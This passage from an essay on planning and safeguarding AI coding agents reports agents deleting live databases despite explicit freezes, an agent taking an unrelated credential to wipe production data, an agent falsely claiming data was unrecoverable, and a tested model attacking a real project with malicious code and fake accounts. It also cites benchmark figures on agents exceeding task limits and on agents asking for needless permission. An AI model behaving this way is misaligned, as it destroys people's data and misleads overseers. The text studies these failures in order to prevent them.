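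Ayman Nadeem goes further than Böckeler in *Plan mode is dead* (2026), which looks back on building Nuanced, a programming app in which a user and an agent worked out a lasting plan before any code existed. Nadeem had expected planning to become the most important part of building software with AI. A plan had two purposes, to instruct the agent precisely and to help people understand what they were building. Nadeem now thinks that better models are rapidly making the first purpose obsolete, because people no longer need to make the decisions a model makes reliably, and that the second matters more than ever but is badly served by plan modes.

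The main evidence is that early users had little interest in the specifications, which an agent had written at length and in a style Nadeem found painful to read. Nuanced responded by adding a guided tour of each document's main points, but this only put more text on the screen. Nadeem concluded that the thinking had been useful, but not the document. A full specification is of little use to people who need a summary before they can use it.

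Other programmers have reached similar conclusions. Jeff (2026), in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, gave up plan mode because models now plan without being told to. Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, argues that each new model makes the previous workflow useless, and counts spec-driven development among the workflows this has happened to. But Zmiev's main example is a trial of 26 instructions about testing, in which agents with no extra instructions did well above average. Like the results on trimmed prompts, it tested instructions about how to work, so it is weak evidence against specifications.

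Tane (2026) takes the opposite view in *How I Use Claude Code* and always approves a written plan before letting Claude write code. A developer in the discussion that 新浪科技 summarizes also defends plan mode for large projects, fearing that without it people will gradually lose their understanding of the code and reviews will become a formality.

Eisele and Nadeem disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both want people to decide what the software should do, and neither wants a long document that nobody reads. They differ mainly on when to make those decisions. According to 新浪科技, Nadeem now prefers a loop in which the agent tries something, checks the result, clarifies what is unclear and adjusts. That works well while a programmer sits at the screen, but an unattended agent needs the answers before it starts. Nadeem's argument is therefore strongest for Job A and for the afternoon of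 prototypes before Job B, and weakest for the hours when Job B runs alone.

Even then, the agent doesn't have to write prose to serve Nadeem's second purpose. The commenter who claimed to work on Claude Code sometimes asks Claude for diagrams or an interactive demonstration of a complex change, and attaches them for colleagues. Nadeem considers the larger problem unsolved. When hundreds of agents change a system at once, nobody can read every conversation, so the agents would have to find the few places where a person's attention matters most.

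### The waterfall charge

Critics of spec-driven development often call it a return to waterfall, in which a team finishes its requirements, then its design, then the code, with little chance to go back. Scott Logic raised this question in the title of its Spec Kit trial. Nadeem agrees with this criticism of Nuanced, whose users went through eight steps from chat to code review. They had to "finish thinking" before they could build, although people often discover what they want by building. Going back to the earlier discussion felt like moving in the wrong direction. Böckeler also trusts small steps more than a large upfront design, and suspects that the method hardly suits small pieces of work.

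Comparing an up-front specification to waterfall is only partly fair. Waterfall projects did much of their damage because a team might wait months to learn that a requirement was wrong. Writing the specification first does little harm when feedback comes quickly. If an agent builds overnight from a two-page specification, the team learns of a wrong requirement the next morning and can correct the specification and run the job again.

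Agents also make it tempting to specify and build far more at once, because doing so is now easy. Eisele keeps the practices of Agile development (the movement that replaced waterfall in many companies) that find mistakes early: short cycles, small releases and frequent review by the people who will use the software. A team that can turn a vague idea into a large program in a morning needs a way to find out just as quickly if the idea was wrong. Eisele also advises against accepting a change of several thousand lines just because it took little effort to make, since small changes are easier to review and undo.

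For Job B, the team could specify only the search page, have the agent build it in the afternoon, and let two staff members try it before anyone writes the specification for the night's work. If the team instead spent three weeks specifying every page and report the company might want next year, the critics would be right, even if the agent then wrote the code quickly.

For Job C, the team can't use this loop on the real records, because the first mistake might send invoices to former customers. The team has to plan more in advance, but it can still test the migration on a copy and correct the specification after each test.

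### Comparisons with direct prompting

Very few controlled experiments have compared specification-first work with direct prompting, and none of the 2026 studies described here both has people write and review a specification and measures the hours they spend on it. Agarwal and colleagues looked for earlier evidence and found mostly small studies, such as one of four projects and one of a course with 14 students, along with frameworks evaluated by their own developers. A larger study of 88,052 sets of proposed code changes looked for signs of specification, such as links to design documents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spec-driven tools.

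Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to a direct test. It divides 36 programming problems into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new written specification and has to extend its earlier code without seeing the tests. One prompt contained only instructions to solve the problem and keep track of the other software the program needed. Another included instructions to plan first and advice about code quality.

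GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 24.0% of stages with the plan-first prompt, compared with 28.1% with the plain prompt. When only the tests of explicitly stated behavior counted, it passed in 67.3% of stages with the plan-first prompt and 66.8% with the plain one. The larger gap is eight stages out of 196, which chance could easily produce, and the plain figure comes from the model's best run with that prompt. The quality advice may also have had its own effect. These results give no reason to expect that telling an agent to "plan first" will help much.

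*CodeSpec* (2026) tests a more elaborate method, in which an agent turns a feature request into specifications that a computer can run as checks. The paper reports that, with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CodeSpec completed 28 of 200 tasks at $0.16 per task attempted, while the best ordinary agent completed 25 at $0.09. Each completed task cost about $1.14 with the specifications and $0.72 without them. CodeSpec also passed more of the individual tests, 49.9% compared with 43.4%. But on a set of 100 tasks from the same benchmark, the ordinary agent completed 24 and CodeSpec completed 17. CodeSpec's developers, who had an interest in its success, ran the comparison themselves.

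Planning by the agent alone seems to help some weaker systems. In *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026), an agent with added planning and memory fixed an average of 33.5% of 500 software faults over three runs, compared with 28.5% for the same agent without them. The main result doesn't show how much of the gain came from planning rather than memory. Newer models also already plan unprompted.

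Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, assume that the specification is worth writing and study how to improve it. They added steps that check each document against the project's files. In an evaluation of 128 runs covering 32 features, a language model judge rated the results 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale when these checks were included. The gain is small, but the checks address the failure Böckeler saw, in which an agent misunderstood what the project already contained.

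These experiments leave out the main reason to plan with an agent, which is to give it facts that only a colleague knows. Each task came with a description, and no person answered questions or corrected the plan, so the extra planning could only organize the information in the request. Pu and colleagues tested the value of such facts more directly by letting agents question a simulated user, which raised success on incomplete requests. The benefit of an interview, a prototype or a reviewed specification probably depends much more on how many such facts it brings out than on the format in which the team records them.

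Evidence from everyday work is thin too. In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) gave 10 to 15 job candidates a similar programming exercise and noticed that those who planned longer then had longer and more complex implementations. Kellogg doesn't know why. Long planning may have produced overcomplicated designs, or candidates who found the exercise hard may have planned more. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, notes that explicit plans can help agents fix faults, but poor plans can make results worse. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on results the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing how quickly a project accepts changes, and how often it later reverses them, with and without a plan file.

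A team can run a more relevant test on its own work, because a second overnight build costs little. It could give one agent a two-page specification and another the full set of Spec Kit documents, with the same facts in both, and have each build the service on its own copy of the data. The team should record the hours people spent on each version and the faults they found in the morning. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so the team would need to repeat the comparison over several jobs to see whether the extra documents save more time than they take to review.

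## When an agent should stop and ask

Some questions come up only after the work has begun, however well a team plans. During Job B, the overnight build, the agent might find two customers with the same phone number and not know whether to merge their records. It can search the files for an answer, make a guess, or stop and ask.

The average value of asking a question is the chance that the agent would otherwise guess wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks to weigh against this: asking interrupts the person's work, the agent spends time waiting, and people lose trust in an agent that asks too much.

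In the afternoon, these costs are small. If the agent has a one-in-five chance of making a $600 mistake, the answer is worth $120, and five minutes of a colleague's time costs about $8. At eleven in the evening, an agent that stops to ask may get no work done until morning. Suppose the lost night costs $500. A wrong guess costs slightly more, because someone also has to spend the morning finding out what went wrong. Stopping is then worth it only if the guess is at least 83% likely to be wrong. In Job C, the live migration, a wrong guess costs $5,600 on average, so stopping is worth it once the chance of error reaches 9%.

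### How an answer loses value

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t) \le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0) \cdot (1 - C_d(t))$$

VOI<sub>*d*</sub>(*t*) is the value of information at time *t* for a missing fact of kind *d*, which can be a goal, a constraint, an input such as a data source, or context. VOI<sub>*d*</sub>(0) is that value at the start of the run. *C<sub>d</sub>*(*t*) is the agent's commitment, the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If 40% of its actions depend on the fact, learning it is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start.

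The definition of commitment is flawed because nearly every action depends on the goal. An agent would count as fully committed to its guess after one step, and learning the true goal would then be worthless. The formula makes more sense if *C* is the share of the job that the agent can no longer correct. Gulati and colleagues assume that an agent can't undo its actions, which is true of sending an invoice but not of most code changes.

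Even so, the formula is useful because it separates commitment from time. An agent that has spent an hour only reading files has committed to almost nothing, so asking a question is still nearly as useful as it was at the start. With a prohibition, commitment can jump from 0 to 1 in a single action, since it is too late to tell an agent not to open the payment details once it has opened them.

### Supplying the missing fact at different times

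Gulati and colleagues tested the idea on 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real programs. They did more than 6,000 runs with four models from late 2025, one of which they tested only on MCP-Atlas.

For each task, the researchers first counted how many actions an agent took when it had the complete request. They then gave it the incomplete request and supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." For comparison, they ran each task with the complete request and with the missing fact never supplied. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of an answer separately from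 an agent's ability to notice that it needed one.

The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing fact | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
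| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through a task raised success almost to the level of the complete request, but by 70% it no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and the models defaulted to JSON, a format meant for programs. When an agent learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, which spreadsheets can open, it used CSV from the start. When they learned it at 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

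Success fell more gradually when an input was missing, probably because agents can find some inputs by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an input remains useful until about halfway through the run. This overstates the window for MCP-Atlas, where the gain over no help was already down to 0.03 at 30% of the way through, but it fits the SWE-Bench Pro results better.

These numbers come from small samples. The goal results on MCP-Atlas cover 18 combinations of task and model, of which 14 succeeded when help came 10% of the way through, nine at 30% and seven at 70%. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" meant the first or second action. The results therefore don't show that help with the goal becomes useless an hour into a ten-hour run.

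### Whether late help is worse than none

The paper's abstract goes further and says that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but its results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. The success rate was 0.68 when a constraint was supplied 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 with no help. Goals and inputs supplied late helped too. The paper also acknowledges in its discussion that late constraints did not lower success below the no-help level.

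The best support for the claim comes from inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 with help at 90% and 0.33 without it. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is about two combinations in 28. TheAgentCompany adds little evidence either way, because the models succeeded at no more than 29% of its tasks even with the complete request.

Late help probably worked better on SWE-Bench Pro because an agent can edit code it has already written. It's therefore still worth sending a missing requirement late to an agent building software, though this will usually save less work than sending it early. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that the agent wouldn't have taken with the complete request rose from zero when help came 10% of the way through to 21.7% when it came at 90%. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the share wasted was lower. A late correction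 can also introduce errors. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, some made rounding mistakes while converting the figures they had already written.

### Whether agents notice that they need to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which models could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, although the paper calls these sessions unscripted. Without that prompt, the models might have asked even less often. All three models date from late 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

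*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller test of asking. It puts three to five "blockers" in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory detail that the agent can neither find nor guess. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in racing data without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about a blocker.

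The test scores the questions as well as the finished work:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real blocker. Recall, *R*, is the share of blockers it asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent therefore can't earn a high score by asking about everything.

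In spring 2026, models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. OpenAI's models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs without noticing gaps in their information. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps, but in 45% of one class of failures, it recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

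Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.7. These appear to be the percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, so comparing scores within the leaderboard is safer than comparing them with the paper's. The top scores are in the range that the spring models reached when they had all the information.

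However, the test's prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. In everyday use, the harness may discourage questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of task in commercial harnesses and found that agents seldom used the built-in tools for asking. Some harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to building.

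Extra instructions raised success from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Codex improved most when told that it must ask or fail. Claude Code improved more when the instructions no longer let it infer answers from the existing code. A team can test its wording by giving its agent a task with a known gap and seeing whether the agent asks about it.

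### Reading first, then asking

An agent may not be able to see what is missing in its first few actions, which is when Gulati and colleagues advise it to confirm the goal. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the blockers in a database task when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

An agent can satisfy both findings by exploring before it builds. Reading commits it to little and reveals gaps that aren't apparent from the request alone. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete client requests, the agent may inspect the files and ask as many rounds of questions as it needs, but it must finish asking before it starts building, and it gets no guidance afterwards. In Job B, the agent could likewise read and ask questions in the afternoon, then build at night.

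### Which questions are worth asking

An agent should ask about a gap in its instructions only if the answer would change the result. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a procedure for code. For each possible question, a model writes two plausible answers and three programs based on each. The procedure then runs all six programs on the same inputs. A question counts as worth asking if the two groups produce different outputs and at least two of the three programs in each group agree.

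When the researchers simply told GPT-5.5 to ask where necessary, 59% of its questions were useful, but it asked only 15% of the questions it should have asked. With CONTRA, 50% of its questions were useful, and it asked 37% of those it should have. The procedure wouldn't work for every gap in Job B, because a search page behaves the same whether or not the agent opened the payment details to test the page.

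Agents find it hard to tell which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, but also 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that would not change it.

People's answers are also less helpful than most tests assume. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, Zhou's 19 participants left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench always gives the missing detail when asked about it, so the benchmark's scores probably overstate how much asking helps in an office. An agent can make a useful reply more likely by stating its assumption and asking whether it is right.

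Checking only whether a task succeeded can hide lucky guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successful runs on ambiguous website tasks and found that in 69 of them, the agent had chosen an item without resolving which one the user meant. Teams reviewing a trial run should therefore check how the agent made its choices as well as whether the result was right.

### Searching, asking and working at the same time

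An agent often has to decide how long to look for an answer before asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures:

$$q(k) = \frac{p\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* is the chance that one search finds it if they do. If both are 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second has 17% if the first fails, and the third has 10% if both fail. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so it soon becomes better to ask.

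Their model also shows that an agent with other work to do may gain by asking earlier. It can work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. If someone on Job B's team will check their messages at ten in the evening, the agent could send its question at eight about the monthly report and build the search page while it waits.

When several agents share one person, each question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for all the waiting questions cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that an agent knows its chances of finding the answer and which work depends on it, but real agents often have to guess. *Calm Agent* (2026) adds that grouping questions reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one.

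### GPT-6 Astra and steering during a run

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask when an answer could materially change the result, but it sometimes stops when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. OpenAI gives no figures for either tendency. Astra scores 65.3 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3, which is consistent with Astra being better at asking, though Astra is also the more capable model. Astra's tendency to stop and ask would help Job B's team in the afternoon but not at night.

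Astra also asks questions that don't require it to stop, and the GPT-6 models can keep working while they wait for a tool's result. A developer could provide a tool for asking the user questions, so that the agent works on other parts of the task until the answer arrives.

A person can also volunteer information before the agent asks. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* explains how a user can send GPT-6 models a new requirement or a change of direction while the models are working. The system queues the message until the model finishes the item it is producing and any tools OpenAI is running for it, then continues with the message included. If the model is waiting for a result or approval from the user's own software, the message stays in the queue until that arrives. If the connection drops, messages still in the queue can be lost.

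Steering lets a person correct a wrong assumption without restarting the run, much as Gulati and colleagues did in their experiment. But it doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started, and a message marked "accepted" may still be in the queue. In Job C, if the agent has started a command that changes 10,000 records, a "stop" message won't interrupt it, so the team needs a separate way to shut down the migration.

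### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

Anthropic recommends giving Claude Fable 5 a short instruction to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change in the scope of the work, or information that only the user can provide. For unattended runs, Anthropic also recommends telling the agent that nobody can answer questions, so it should go ahead with any reversible action that follows from the request. This is partly because Fable 5 occasionally asks for permission it doesn't need late in a long session.

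OpenAI's suggested text for GPT-6 also tells the agent to continue unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. It puts more emphasis on when to ask, telling the agent to first do all the work it already has authority to do so that the person can approve a concrete result. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends telling the model which ambiguities are important enough to ask about.

Preparing the work first makes sense when an agent needs approval, because a manager can judge a finished web page more easily than a proposal for one, and the agent loses no time waiting. But OpenAI's text applies the same rule to clarifying questions, and Gulati and colleagues' results suggest this is a mistake when the goal is unclear. If an agent builds a complete report for the wrong quarter, the team has something concrete to review, but it would have saved more time by answering a question beforehand.

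OpenAI's text also says that read-only actions don't need permission, so it would let the agent in Job B open the payment details without asking. Anthropic's rule has the same gap, since reading a file is neither destructive nor a change in scope. Neither rule can replace a written ban. Both also depend on the agent noticing when it should pause, and the agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment seldom asked when constraints were missing.

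Neither company has published a test of its rule against alternatives, so the version below for Job B is also a starting point to test and adjust:

> Before you build anything, spend up to 30 minutes reading the project, keeping to the limits in the specification. Then send us one list of questions whose answers would change what you build, what you may use or how we will judge the result. For each question, tell us what you will assume if we don't answer. Leave out anything you can answer from the files. Nobody can answer questions from 6 p.m. onward. If you can easily undo a choice, make it, record it in the decisions file with the alternative you rejected, and continue. Where you can, leave work that depends on an uncertain choice until last. If a part would require you to cross a limit or do something you cannot undo, stop work on that part, explain why in the decisions file and continue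 with the rest. Stop the whole run if you find you are connected to the live system, or if you can do nothing more that is useful within the limits.

The rule would sort some likely questions as follows:

| Question or discovery | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will a second office use the service? | Ask before starting | The answer could change the whole design |
| Should searches include closed accounts? | Ask before starting | The files don't show what staff need |
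| How should search results be sorted? | Assume and log | Changing the order takes a minute |
| Two customers share a phone number | Show both and log it | Merging their records would be harder to undo |
| A fast search seems to need a new database index | Stop that part | The database structure must not change |
| The "copy" is actually the live database | Stop the run | Any further edit could affect real customers |

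For most of what it discovers during the night, the agent should log an assumption or skip the affected part, because stopping everything would be nearly as bad as guessing wrong. The team can also use the log in the morning to see what to check. If the agent assumed alphabetical order for the results but staff want the newest customers first, somebody can find the entry and ask for the change without reading the code.

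In Job C, the agent should make far fewer assumptions on its own. It can still choose how to lay out its progress report, but should stop before acting on an account code that nobody has explained. The team can make those stops much cheaper by keeping somebody on call. If an answer takes ten minutes and costs $50 in total, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a $5,600 mistake reaches about 1%.

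## How to limit what an agent can do to live systems

A colleague on call can help only if the agent stops to ask. If Job C's agent misreads an account code without noticing, it will carry on, and because the system is live, each mistake will affect real customers at once. If Job B goes wrong overnight, the team can run it again, but rerunning Job C wouldn't withdraw the wrong invoices. Restoring yesterday's records would erase the orders customers placed overnight.

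Planning reduces the number of wrong guesses an agent makes. A team can also limit how far the damage from one wrong action can spread (the blast radius) by controlling which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there. In the planning formula, these controls lower *L*, the loss per gap.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent, which makes software from a user's descriptions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

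According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Lemkin had told the agent this many times, including eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway. When some database queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands on the live records.

The instructions therefore prohibited the action that did the damage. They didn't mention that the development and live versions shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't known. A warning that every command would act on real records might have helped, but the agent had already disregarded eleven other warnings.

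Permissions would have been more reliable. The agent didn't need the live records to build the app, and with a separate development database, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Replit announced that separation within 72 hours, and its documentation now describes agent sessions that connect to a development database while the published app uses another. Replit also announced a planning mode that makes no changes, but SaaStr doubts that this enforces a true freeze.

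The agent then falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. SaaStr recovered its data, but says the false claim nearly prevented this. Before the run, a team should find out how to restore its data rather than rely on the agent to explain it afterwards.

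### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its live database was deleted on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

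The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

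The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, according to its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

Crane's post quotes one of the agent's rules, never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them, but doesn't quote the original request. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume. The rule also didn't tell the agent which credentials it could use, or to stop if one failed. Adding those limits would probably have made the deletion less likely. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken the rules it was given. That explanation is plausible, but models generate such explanations after the event,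 and they can be as unreliable as the Replit agent's statement about rollback.

Several safeguards could have prevented the loss or shortened it. The token could have been kept out of files the agent could read, or it could have lacked permission to delete anything. The deletion could have required a person's approval, and the backups could have been stored somewhere else. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

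Crane says Railway's tokens had no limits at all. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious, and Crane's token covered the whole account. As Abdelwahab describes them, project tokens can restrict a program to a single environment, but not which actions it can take there. Even a project token created to change the live site's address might therefore have been able to delete the live site's data. Crane asks for tokens that limit both where a program can act and what it can do there.

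A weaker agent might have given up when the credential failed. More capable agents are better at getting around obstacles, so a team should look for every credential the agent could find, including those the team never meant it to use.

Reports of similar accidents have continued. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described an agent that had access to a production server and deleted a finished season.

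### UnderSpecBench

Accident reports can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody writes about the runs that go well. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do with a test called UnderSpecBench, released in July. The test has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old files, restarting a program or undoing a release. Each family is based on a documented accident, a security flaw or the known behavior of a tool.

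Each family has 32 versions of the same request, which combine four degrees of clarity about the action, four degrees of certainty about the target, and two sizes of blast radius. The files, tools and correct action are the same in all 32 versions. There are 2,208 prompts across all the families.

Five agent-model pairs attempted the prompts in isolated containers, with confirmations switched off. Programs compared the system's state before and after each run. A run counted as safe only if the agent made the intended change and no others. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong thing or used a broader or more destructive command than the task needed.

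Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the pairing of model and harness. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness acted most often, in 83.0% of its runs. It had the highest rate of safe successes, at 36.8%, but also crossed boundaries in the largest share of runs, at 46.3%. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks might therefore have ranked this pairing first despite its violations.

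The table shows how the wording affected the runs in which agents acted, averaged over the five pairings. A run can count as both "wrong target" and "too broad".

| Wording of the request | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest action | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest action | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
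| Small blast radius | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Large blast radius | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Most of the harm came from requests that didn't identify exactly what to act on. When a request referred to something like "the old one", agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and acted on it. Vague wording about the action caused less harm, because an agent that knew exactly what to work on could often infer the intended action.

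Agents were barely more cautious when the request suggested that their actions could do widespread damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. A weakness of this comparison is that only the wording of the request changed. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way, and might reasonably have given them more weight than the wording.

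How often agents went too far also depended on the kind of system. On tasks that changed one item, such as an issue in a tracker or a file in a project, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs, depending on the type of task. The figure was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure settings. These settings are shared, so a change meant for one program can affect all the others. Job C contains both kinds of action. Moving one customer's record affects one customer, but changing what status 7 means in a shared table affects every program that reads it.

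### How far the vague prompts resemble ordinary requests

For each request, Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit version by hand, then swapped phrases mechanically to produce 31 less explicit ones. This left some uncertainty about the target in three-quarters of the prompts. The overall violation rates depend heavily on this mix, which the researchers chose, and nobody knows how common such uncertainty is in real work.

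The conditions also differed from those in most offices. A real operator often knows which server a colleague means, and a harness may require confirmation before deleting anything. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, none of which was among the strongest available by July 2026. Ji and colleagues say that their rates don't predict how often accidents will happen in a system where people approve actions.

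People do write such requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples adapted from an internal log of accidents and near misses. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server. Another wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else.

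The comparison between exact and vague targets is therefore more useful than the overall rate. Naming the exact database, table or account takes a few seconds and removes the kind of gap that agents handled worst. But it isn't enough alone. Agents that acted still went too far in 31.4% of runs with an exact target, although some of those requests were vague in other ways.

### What a written limit can't do

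Written limits prevent a lot of harm. Huang and colleagues found that agents kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the request stated them. But at that rate, if lapses are independent, an agent has a 48% chance of breaking a limit at least once in 50 runs. That risk might be tolerable for a rule about file names, but not for one that protects the only copy of the customer records.

Agents can also cause harm for reasons unrelated to gaps in the specification. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside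 the test that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Its technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

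Moving customer records doesn't involve breaking into anything, so these tests provide little evidence of how often Job C would go wrong. But where the model could already identify that an attack would harm real people, adding that warning to its instructions would have given it no new information. AISI concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the same reasoning applies to a live database.

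### Limits that software enforces

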